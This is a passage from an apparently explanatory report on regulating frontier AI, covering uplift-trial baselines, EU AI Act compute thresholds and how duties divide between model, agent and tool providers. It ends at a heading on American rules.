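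The baseline of "whatever people could have used instead" changes whenever a company releases a model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator requires extra safeguards only when a new model raises a novice's chance of success by at least 2 percentage points over the best available alternative.

| What the novice uses | Chance of success | Gain over the previous row | Gain over the internet without AI |
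|---|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 2.0% | | |
| Model A | 3.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Model B | 5.0% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Model C | 6.5% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Model D | 8.0% | 1.5 points | 6.0 points |

No model triggers the rule, yet the novice's chance of success has quadrupled, from 20 in a thousand attempts to 80. A rule based on ratios would be even less likely to flag the later models, since Model A multiplies the chance by 1.75 and Model D by only 1.23. A new scaffold or design program could also add a row to the table without anyone releasing a new model.

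Real results also depend on the baseline. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, people writing virology protocols made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes with the model, 6.5 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 with only the internet, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings. The new model cut mistakes by about a third compared with Opus 4.6 and by nearly two thirds compared with the internet.

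Companies use both comparisons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, says Opus 4 performed significantly better in the company's trials than both Google search and its earlier models. Anthropic now says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That is reasonable as long as the strict safeguards for earlier models also apply to the new one. Its periodic risk reports should also make a slow accumulation of uplift easier to notice.

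Search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, so an ordinary search can give someone in a control group the help that the trial is supposed to withhold. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers, and Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search page without them. This keeps AI help out of the control group, but the baseline is then an internet that most people no longer use. If researchers left the answers on, and Model C from the invented table generated them, they could measure an uplift of only 1.5 points for Model D and still report it as uplift "over the internet".

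*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists AI use within control groups as a threat to a trial's validity. It also finds that organisations define uplift differently. RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. Many capability thresholds refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether people in the baseline already have AI. Two companies could therefore apply the same threshold to the same model and reach different decisions.

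### Whether marginal comparison is fair

The main argument for marginal comparison is that it keeps regulators from blaming AI for providing information already available in a library. If a model repeats a dangerous fact from a textbook, the user could have looked it up, so blocking the answer would burden students and researchers while barely slowing an attacker. California's law on frontier models has a related exclusion for publicly accessible information. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the framework clarifies disputes in which people made different assumptions about existing risks and defences.

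Anthropic replies to the library argument that a library does not help people use what is in it. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and people who get stuck cannot ask a web page a question. This is a good objection to asking only whether a fact is public somewhere, but a weaker one to uplift trials, because people in the control group have to find and understand the information themselves, and their difficulties lower the baseline score.

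Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, object that developers may be falsely reassured by the belief that weapons work requires tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His success with explosives is limited evidence about biology, but it shows why an average over paid volunteers, most of whom fail, may reveal little about the rare person who keeps going. Anthropic's small laboratory pilot in 2024 also gives their argument some support. Its eight participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on basic tasks, although the model gave no visible uplift.

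The moving baseline is a harder problem, because both ways of choosing the baseline have a legitimate use. If Models A to C are already available and nobody can recall them, withholding Model D prevents only the 1.5 points of risk it adds. A developer deciding whether to release Model D needs that figure. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or on screening DNA orders needs the 6-point figure, since its defences have to cope with everything attackers can use. Researchers could measure both figures by keeping one control group without AI and giving another the best tools and models already on the market.

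## Training-compute thresholds and the capability they do not count

Uplift trials can take weeks, and their results depend on who takes part and what else those people could have used. Lawmakers who wanted to know in advance which models need close attention chose to use the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a law presumes that a model needs closer regulation. Tools and scaffolds can increase what people can do with a model, but they are not included in its count of training operations.

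### Estimating training compute

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, contains one such threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should estimate their compute. For many language models, two figures are enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

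One of the Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A rule based on parameter count alone would rank the first model higher, even though the second took more compute.

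The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Developers of other models can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved. The Commission calculates about 10^23 FLOP for an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips running at half their peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second.

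Developers may estimate training compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. This leaves some uncertainty near a threshold, since a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have taken almost 1.2 × 10^25 to train.

### What the thresholds trigger

| Training compute | What follows |
|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose. Its provider must document it, inform firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. |
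| Above 10^25 FLOP | The AI Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Some American rules use this figure, including California's definition of a frontier model. |

The Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold, while the 10^23 threshold comes from the guidelines, which are not binding. Some providers of free, openly licensed models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by GovAI, describes another American use of 10^26. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, used it to identify "controlled models", but the US government announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework.

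A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. It cannot use safeguards as grounds for this, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. The Commission advises providers who contest the presumption to describe the tools they expect the model to use. Tools can therefore influence the decision about a model above the threshold, but nobody has to submit this information for a model below it.

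### What the Commission counts

For the 10^25 threshold, a provider adds up the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, including fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
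| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a parent model for distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning |
| | Research that improves the model only through what the developer's staff learn |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The rule for models without systemic risk covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights.

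The exception for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger parent, can leave a large amount of compute uncounted. Suppose a parent with 400 billion parameters took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and then generates a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating the text requires only forward passes, which take about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then trains a student with 8 billion parameters on this text and nine trillion other tokens, which takes another 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's total is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the threshold, although some of its ability comes from a parent well above the threshold.

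This exception is defensible because counting the parent's training would put every student of a frontier model above the threshold, including tiny ones that can do very little. But it also makes a low compute total weak evidence of low ability when the developer has a much stronger model to distil from.

### Modifying a model that someone else trained

When a developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. An outside firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

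| What the outside firm does | Training compute it spends | Share of the one-third line |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains the model heavily | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 150% |
| Fine-tunes it for a particular job | 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
| Adds a browser, code execution and specialist software | None | 0% |

The last firm could have changed what people can do with the model more than either of the other two. It may have duties as the provider of a system, but the rule for modified models does not apply to it.

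The Commission made the line relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If the outside firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Oddly, a firm in the example that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the line if it can find out or estimate the original figure, but becomes a provider if it cannot.

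Few modifications come close to the one-third threshold. In the survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The Commission acknowledges that few firms may currently meet the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The threshold is also only indicative. In principle, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission has some room to act on a modification that falls below the threshold but has serious effects.

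A firm that exceeds the compute threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's justification is that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. As Goemans and colleagues argue, the provider also could not reasonably foresee the effect of many scaffolds on risk, but a person who writes such a scaffold does not take on any of these duties by doing so.

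The original provider does have to consider the scaffolds it can foresee. The EU's code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is a voluntary way for providers to meet their duties under the Act. Its signatories recognise that systemic-risk assessments should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software that others may integrate the model into and the computing power available when it runs. So the compute threshold determines which models need an assessment, but the assessment can cover much more than the model's training.

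### Heavy inference on a smaller model

Using more compute when a model runs, known as inference, can also improve its results. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift from more training to more inference could undermine governance based on training-compute thresholds. A model below the threshold could perform like one above it if its user paid for enough inference.

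Adding inference compute to the total would not solve this, because an amount that makes a real difference to one attacker is tiny compared with the compute used in training. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, leaving aside the extra work that long inputs require. An attempt of 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's test of Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, would therefore take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about two millionths of the training compute. Even ten thousand such attempts would add only about 2%.

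OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are a possible example. Epoch AI thinks that o3 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that the smaller o4-mini probably took less, though this is partly guesswork because OpenAI has not published its training figures. The two models performed about equally in the hacking challenges that OpenAI ran for ChatGPT agent. Both are reasoning models, which use extra inference to work through a problem before answering, and this could explain o4-mini's strength. Distillation from a larger model, if there was any, could also explain it. Either would be a problem for a threshold based on training compute.

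Ord distinguished inference by users from inference that a developer does during training, for example to produce better training data. Inference during training has more ambiguous effects on governance. The Commission's rules count much of it, since they include the compute used to generate private synthetic data even if the developer discards most of that data. They do not count inference by users after release, and the computing capacity available for it is growing quickly. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times while computing capacity in general grew 2.6 times.

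Ord also thought that a shift towards inference by users would make openly available or stolen weights less important, because anyone who had them would still need a lot of computing to get the best performance. This is more reassuring for tasks that require enormous amounts of inference than for tasks like AISI's, where Mythos Preview took over the simulated network within 100 million tokens in some attempts.

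### Specialist scientific models

A model can be trained with a lot of compute and still fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the lower threshold, to transcribe speech, play chess or simulate weather and physical systems. The Commission does not regard these models as general-purpose if they can do only a narrow set of tasks.

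A model that only designs proteins would seem to belong with these examples, although none of them is a biological model. Its task is narrow, and it outputs a molecule's structure or sequence instead of ordinary language. Epoch AI also searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none publicly disclosed. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk despite its low compute, but only if the model is general-purpose, so this power would not cover a protein-design model that is not general-purpose.

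When a language model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations runs a protein model that supplies the dangerous design, the language model's provider has to assess the combination if it is foreseeable. The protein model's provider has no corresponding duty under the rules for general-purpose models. If the language model is below the threshold, neither provider has to assess systemic risk.

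A legislator could set a separate, lower threshold for biological models. That would cover the narrow models, but it would still be based only on training compute, so a small model trained on unusually valuable data could remain below it.

### Compute as a first filter

Compute has an advantage over any capability test because the developer knows it before the model exists, having had to plan the training run and reserve the chips in advance. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the main run begins and, if they expect to cross 10^25, to notify the Commission within two weeks. A regulator can then ask about security and testing while there is still time to influence them.

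The estimate is also easy to make, because a developer can calculate it from records it already keeps. Poor elicitation can lower a test score, but it cannot lower this estimate.

Training compute is harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI has to infer many companies' figures from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it gives no figure for some models, such as o3. The number is hard to dispute only with access to the developer's records, which the Commission can request.

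Training compute is also somewhat related to danger, since models trained with more of it generally do better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls it a useful proxy for capability. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP spares most small firms because training above it is too expensive for them. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's comments suggest that training it cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

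But the connection between training compute and capability is loose, and it changes as developers find more efficient training methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. The Commission itself describes compute as an imperfect proxy and says it will keep looking for easy-to-use alternatives.

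These weaknesses matter less if crossing the threshold only starts an inquiry. The provider of a weak model above the threshold then has to do some paperwork and argue its case to the Commission. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error, because no one has to notify the Commission about that model. Distillation, heavy inference and added tools all lead to this second error, so a regulator that relies on training compute also needs some way to identify capable models that used little of it.

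### How many models are above the lines

The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, with estimates of hundreds within a few years.

| Threshold | Models above it | Forecast |
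|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 in May 2025 | |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 by mid-2025, with 22 more uncertain | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | First model in February 2025 (Grok-3) | About 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030 |

The forecast for 10^25 is from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and the other figures are from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's forecasts for 10^26 cover only notable models and are very uncertain, with a range of about 10 to 80 models for the start of 2027.

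Counting models makes the problem look larger than counting companies does. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, some of which may not sell in the EU. Twelve was still within the range the chairs had assumed. The number of developers will probably grow as training gets cheaper, but more slowly than the number of models.

A fixed threshold also falls behind the frontier quickly. GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold, and Grok-3 with 4.6 × 10^26, 46 times the threshold. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's central forecast, they will become ten times larger about every 18 months.

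The chairs suggested remedies including a higher threshold, a quick procedure for contesting the presumption, and thresholds based partly on capability. They also wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. That limit is consistent with the Act, which defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but it is less suited to dangers that depend on a fixed level of ability, because those remain after better models appear.

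Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP could exclude Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic gave stricter safeguards after its 2025 uplift trial. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably trained the model with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could be on either side of the new threshold.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, notes that the consultation version proposed setting the lower threshold, for general-purpose models, at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10^23 after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, did not represent what the Act should cover.

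The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, and says it must do so when technological developments require it. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In November 2025 the technology industry group CCIA complained that the proposed amendments to the Act had missed the chance to raise the threshold (Euronews, 2025).

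LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but not the criteria for systemic-risk models. By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The amendments to the AI Act took effect in July. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists changes to deadlines, prohibited uses and the rules for machinery, but none to the 10^25 threshold. It still gives 10^23 as the threshold for general-purpose models.

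## How EU law divides duties between model and system providers

A firm that only adds tools to another company's model normally falls outside the AI Act's rules for model providers, but it may come under the Act's separate rules for systems. The model rules depend on how general and capable a model is, while the system rules depend mainly on what the provider intends the system to be used for. A dangerous ability that appears only when a model and its tools work together can fall outside both sets of rules.

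### The two tracks and recital 97

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, contains the definitions that both sets of duties use. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

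A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Hacker and Holweg (2026) explain in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* how the Act sorts systems into four risk levels, largely by purpose. The Act bans some practices, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Limited-risk systems come with transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to an AI, and the remaining systems come with hardly any duties. An agent that books restaurant tables would usually be limited-risk, while one that handles job applications could be high-risk, even if both run on the same model.

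Legislators designed this track for products with a specific purpose. A general-purpose model has none, so late in the process they added a separate chapter for such models, with the documentation and systemic-risk duties tied to the compute thresholds.

Recital 97 connects the rules for models with the rules for systems. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the binding articles.) Under recital 97, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A company that builds its own model into its own system has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider. If another firm builds the system, the duties are split between the two companies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a third-party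 model as two regulated objects, with one provider responsible for the model and the other for the agent.

The Act never defines "AI model" by itself, so some components are hard to assign to either the model or the system. One example is retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Hacker and Holweg assign retrieval to the system because it leaves the weights unchanged, and the same reasoning applies to scaffolds and tools. They also argue that if retrieval counted as part of the model, a small firm that added a document search could take on a model provider's duties.

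### Tools as grounds for designating a model

Article 51(1)(b) lets the European Commission designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria. Point (e) covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

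Tools can therefore affect whether a model is designated as posing systemic risk, even though they don't affect the compute count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the systemic-risk threshold, and the model matches the leading models at hacking once it has a debugger and a good scaffold. The Commission could designate the model, but only after someone noticed what it can do with those tools. The resulting duties would fall on the model's provider, even if another firm wrote the scaffold and connected the debugger. The annex also doesn't specify whether the tools a model "has access to" include those that customers attach or only those that its provider offers.

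### What the code of practice requires developers to foresee

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to providers of systemic-risk models and not to AI systems, but it requires those providers to consider foreseeable software, so their assessments also take systems into account.

The code also uses "model" more broadly than engineers do. It counts versions with access to different tools, or with different safeguards, as versions of one model. A risk assessment generally has to cover the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. Engineers would call several of these versions systems, so a developer cannot meet the code's requirements by testing the weights alone.

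The code lists two possible sources of systemic risk that involve tools, and a developer has to consider both. It classes the ability to use tools as a model capability, and access to tools, including other AI systems, as an "affordance", something the model's configuration or surroundings allow it to do. In the earlier arithmetic example, knowing which numbers to enter would be a capability and having the calculator would be an affordance.

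Appendix 3.2 requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art methods, such as adjusting the scaffold, tools and inference compute. Their elicitation must at least match both what relevant attackers could get out of the model and the scaffolds and tools that people will probably use with it.

| Scaffold or tool | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| One that the developer plans or is considering | Test the model with equivalent scaffolding or tool access |
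| One already used with similar models, if the developer knows of it | Do the same, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model |
| One that a relevant attacker could build | Match that attacker's skill at elicitation |
| One that appears after release | Watch for it, and reassess if it seriously undermines the earlier safety judgement |
| One that its owner keeps secret | Leave a safety margin for later gains and for tests that elicited too little |

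The list is demanding, but it doesn't require a developer to predict every invention. The second row depends on what the developer knows, which could give developers a reason not to investigate. The code partly prevents this by requiring developers to monitor their models after release, and it suggests methods such as following software repositories and public forums. Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable versions, including one with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

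The third row is harder to apply. For theft of the weights, the code describes one kind of outside attacker in detail, a group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It doesn't profile the people who might misuse a model, so developers choose these attackers in their own risk scenarios and could choose weak ones. However, they must send a report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how they elicited the model's abilities, what they assumed about the systems people would build, and the foreseeable conditions under which their safety judgement would no longer hold. A regulator can question those choices more easily than an outsider reading a system card can.

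In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) still consider the standard too vague. They want the AI Office to explain what a developer must do about "foreseeable" integration into agents. For example, the code does not specify whether a developer should test every popular scaffold or a few representative ones.

The code is clearer about new tools. The developer must update its report if extra tools or more inference compute materially change what a model can do, and this undermines the developer's reasons for judging the risk acceptable. It must finish the new assessment before releasing a change of its own, but has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of a change made by another firm. The same browser or debugger could therefore require an assessment before release if the developer adds it, but only after people have begun using it if another firm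 does.

Under Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), following the code does not create a presumption that the provider has complied with the Act (a "presumption of conformity"), though providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, write that following the code does create this presumption.

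### One agent and four firms

A hypothetical supply chain illustrates how the duties are divided. Firm A trains a model above the systemic-risk threshold and sells access to it. Firm B uses the model to build an agent that finds security flaws in company networks and proves each one with a working exploit. Firm C, a retailer, runs the agent on its own network. Firm D makes an analysis program that the agent uses to search software for errors. In A's tests, the model takes over a practice network in 10% of attempts. B's agent, using D's program, succeeds in 60% of attempts.

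| Firm | Main duties for the security agent | What changes if the agent is put to a high-risk use, such as hiring |
|---|---|---|
| A, the model's provider | Document the model, give B the information it needs, assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents | Agree in writing what information and access to give the high-risk system's provider |
| B, the agent's provider | Obey the prohibitions, support staff training in AI, follow transparency rules where they apply | Meet all the high-risk duties if B intends the use |
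| C, the deployer | Obey the prohibitions, support staff training in AI | Monitor the system, or take over the provider's duties if C changed its purpose |
| D, the tool's maker | None, if the program is ordinary software | Make the same kind of written agreement as A, unless the program is free and open-source |

On the usual reading of the Act, B has no systemic-risk duty, regardless of the gap between 10% and 60%. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and it requires the models' providers to assess that risk. B has not changed any weights, so it does not meet the one-third compute threshold for modified models either.

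Hacker and Holweg mention one way around this. A court might treat an agent builder that introduces significant new risks as the provider of a new model, even if it spent less than a third of the original training compute. They also give the main objection, that the new risks arise in the system and so may lie outside the model chapter. The EU's Court of Justice has not settled the point. The objection seems stronger for B, whose scaffold only calls the model, than for a firm that also fine-tunes it.

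That leaves A, which should have tested its model in a comparable system if it knew that similar agents were already in use. It might then have found a figure closer to 60%. If D's program came out after A released the model, A only has to reassess once it learns of the change. Until then, nobody in the chain has a duty to find out whether the complete system poses a systemic risk, although B is best placed to measure it.

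The high-risk rules do not fill this gap. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Neither hacking nor biological design is among them. The entry on critical infrastructure covers systems that help run it safely, not systems that could be used to attack it. A system can also be high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. Hacker and Holweg conclude that neither annex covers a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on computers worldwide. Nannini and colleagues list transparency rules and cybersecurity law as applying to coding agents, but not the high-risk rules.

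Lawyers disagree about whether B's agent would become high-risk if B sold it as a general-purpose assistant. Hacker and Holweg argue that a system is high-risk only if its provider specifically intends a high-risk use. But Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other materials pointed to such uses. Even under the draft guidelines, B's assistant would be high-risk because an employer could use it to screen applicants, and its ability to break into networks would not affect the classification. A provider that sold the agent only for security testing would therefore avoid being classified as high-risk.

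If C repurposes the agent for hiring, C becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the Omnibus, B must then cooperate by giving C technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. B can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg point out that this duty to cooperate does not cover model providers, so C may struggle to get information that only A has about the training data. They propose extending the duty to A. The written agreements in the table help less here, because C may never have dealt with A directly.

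The Act does not apply to systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If D's program were a protein-design model built only for researchers, D might have no duties under the Act. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a government that combined a model with its own classified files for those purposes alone. Systems under free and open-source licences are exempt too, unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or transparency rules.

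One of the Omnibus amendments shows that legislators can write a misuse rule for system providers. It bans systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and any system whose design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026. Compliance with a similar rule for B would depend on whether its agent could foreseeably help outsiders break into networks and whether B had taken reasonable steps to prevent that. Such a rule would be harder to write because the same exploit can be used in an attack or in a security test that the network's owner ordered.

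### Deadlines and regulators after the Omnibus

The model rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, so A's duties are enforceable now. The high-risk rules were due to start on the same day, but the Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law.

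High-risk systems on the market before these dates get a further grace period, which ends if the provider significantly changes the design. Providers of agents keep adding tools to them, and the regulation does not specify whether a new tool counts as a significant change. A provider that connects one after the deadline could therefore face a dispute over whether the high-risk rules apply.

The Omnibus also changed who supervises some agents. National authorities normally oversee systems, while the Commission oversees general-purpose models. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both, with exceptions including some sectors that already have their own regulators. It can demand information, carry out inspections, impose fines and withdraw a system from the market. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on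 AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) dates the change to 27 July.

One authority can examine both the model and the agent when OpenAI or Anthropic sells its own agent. It can ask why the developer tested the model with one set of tools and sold it with another. In the invented chain, the AI Office supervises A and a national authority supervises B, so neither automatically sees the whole system. If A bought B, the AI Office would usually supervise both. The agent's high-risk status would not change, but A could no longer treat the agent as another firm's integration, so A would have to test its model with B's tools and monitor the model inside B's agent.

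### Whether agents need their own rules

The European Commission considers the existing definitions of a system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover agents. It calls its views on regulating them "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, took a similar view in April.

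The Commission is probably right about the definitions. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every part of the definition of an AI system. But a definition only determines which rules apply, and those rules may require very little. Hacker and Holweg note that a "general-purpose AI system", the category Virkkunen mentioned, carries materially the same duties as any other AI system. Classifying B's agent as a general-purpose system would not, by itself, oblige B to test whether the agent helps attackers.

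Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, the part of a scaffold that divides a job into pieces, assigns them to different agents and checks the results. One orchestrating agent can direct many others, so its errors, or malicious instructions given to it, can spread widely. They consider creating a new legal category, the "GPAI agent" (general-purpose AI agent), for agents that many other firms build on. The firm that assembled such an agent would have duties like those of a model provider, adapted to matters such as safe tool use and limits on autonomy.

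They argue mainly that the new category would be efficient, because one firm could assess a widely used agent once instead of every customer having to assess it. They add that scaffolds can create risks of their own, that a powerful agent may run on models below the compute thresholds, and that its uses may not legally count as high-risk. All of these points apply to an agent like B's except the one about compute, because A's model is above the threshold.

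They nevertheless conclude there is "no major urgency" for reform. They think most of the danger comes from the underlying model, which the Act already covers, and that an agent typically uses the model's abilities without adding new ones. A second set of duties would also burden the many small firms that build agents. For the remaining risks, they point to civil liability and other EU laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, mostly from December 2027.

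The argument about the underlying model is convincing for agents that run on a few leading models, as most popular products do. It is weaker where tools supply the ability or where a good scaffold makes up for a weaker model, as AISLE's scanner partly did when it found real flaws with OpenAI's cheapest model. The Cyber Resilience Act also mainly deals with a different problem, protecting a product from attackers. B could make an agent that nobody can hijack but that is still very good at breaking into other people's networks.

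Gardhouse and Oueslati see the same imbalance in the current law. In their reading, only model providers have to address malicious misuse of agents, while agent providers have general cybersecurity duties. In the longer paper with Kolt, they doubt, as Goemans and colleagues do, that model providers can foresee what others will build, and conclude that somebody has to keep assessing the risks after deployment. They would still leave some measures at the model level. For instance, preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable when its developer does it once than when every agent builder tries separately.

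Their more immediate proposals do not require a new category. They are technical standards that cover agents, and AI Office guidance on foreseeable integration and on harms from interactions between agents. Such guidance could make A test its model with more realistic tools, but it could not require B to assess systemic risk, because the Act gives that duty only to model providers.

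## How American rules define what is regulated

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. Its rules for advanced models come from state legislatures, a presidential order and export controls. The state laws use training compute to determine which models they cover, the order uses classified tests of hacking ability, and one export-control letter named two of Anthropic's models.

### SB 1047 and the tools clause

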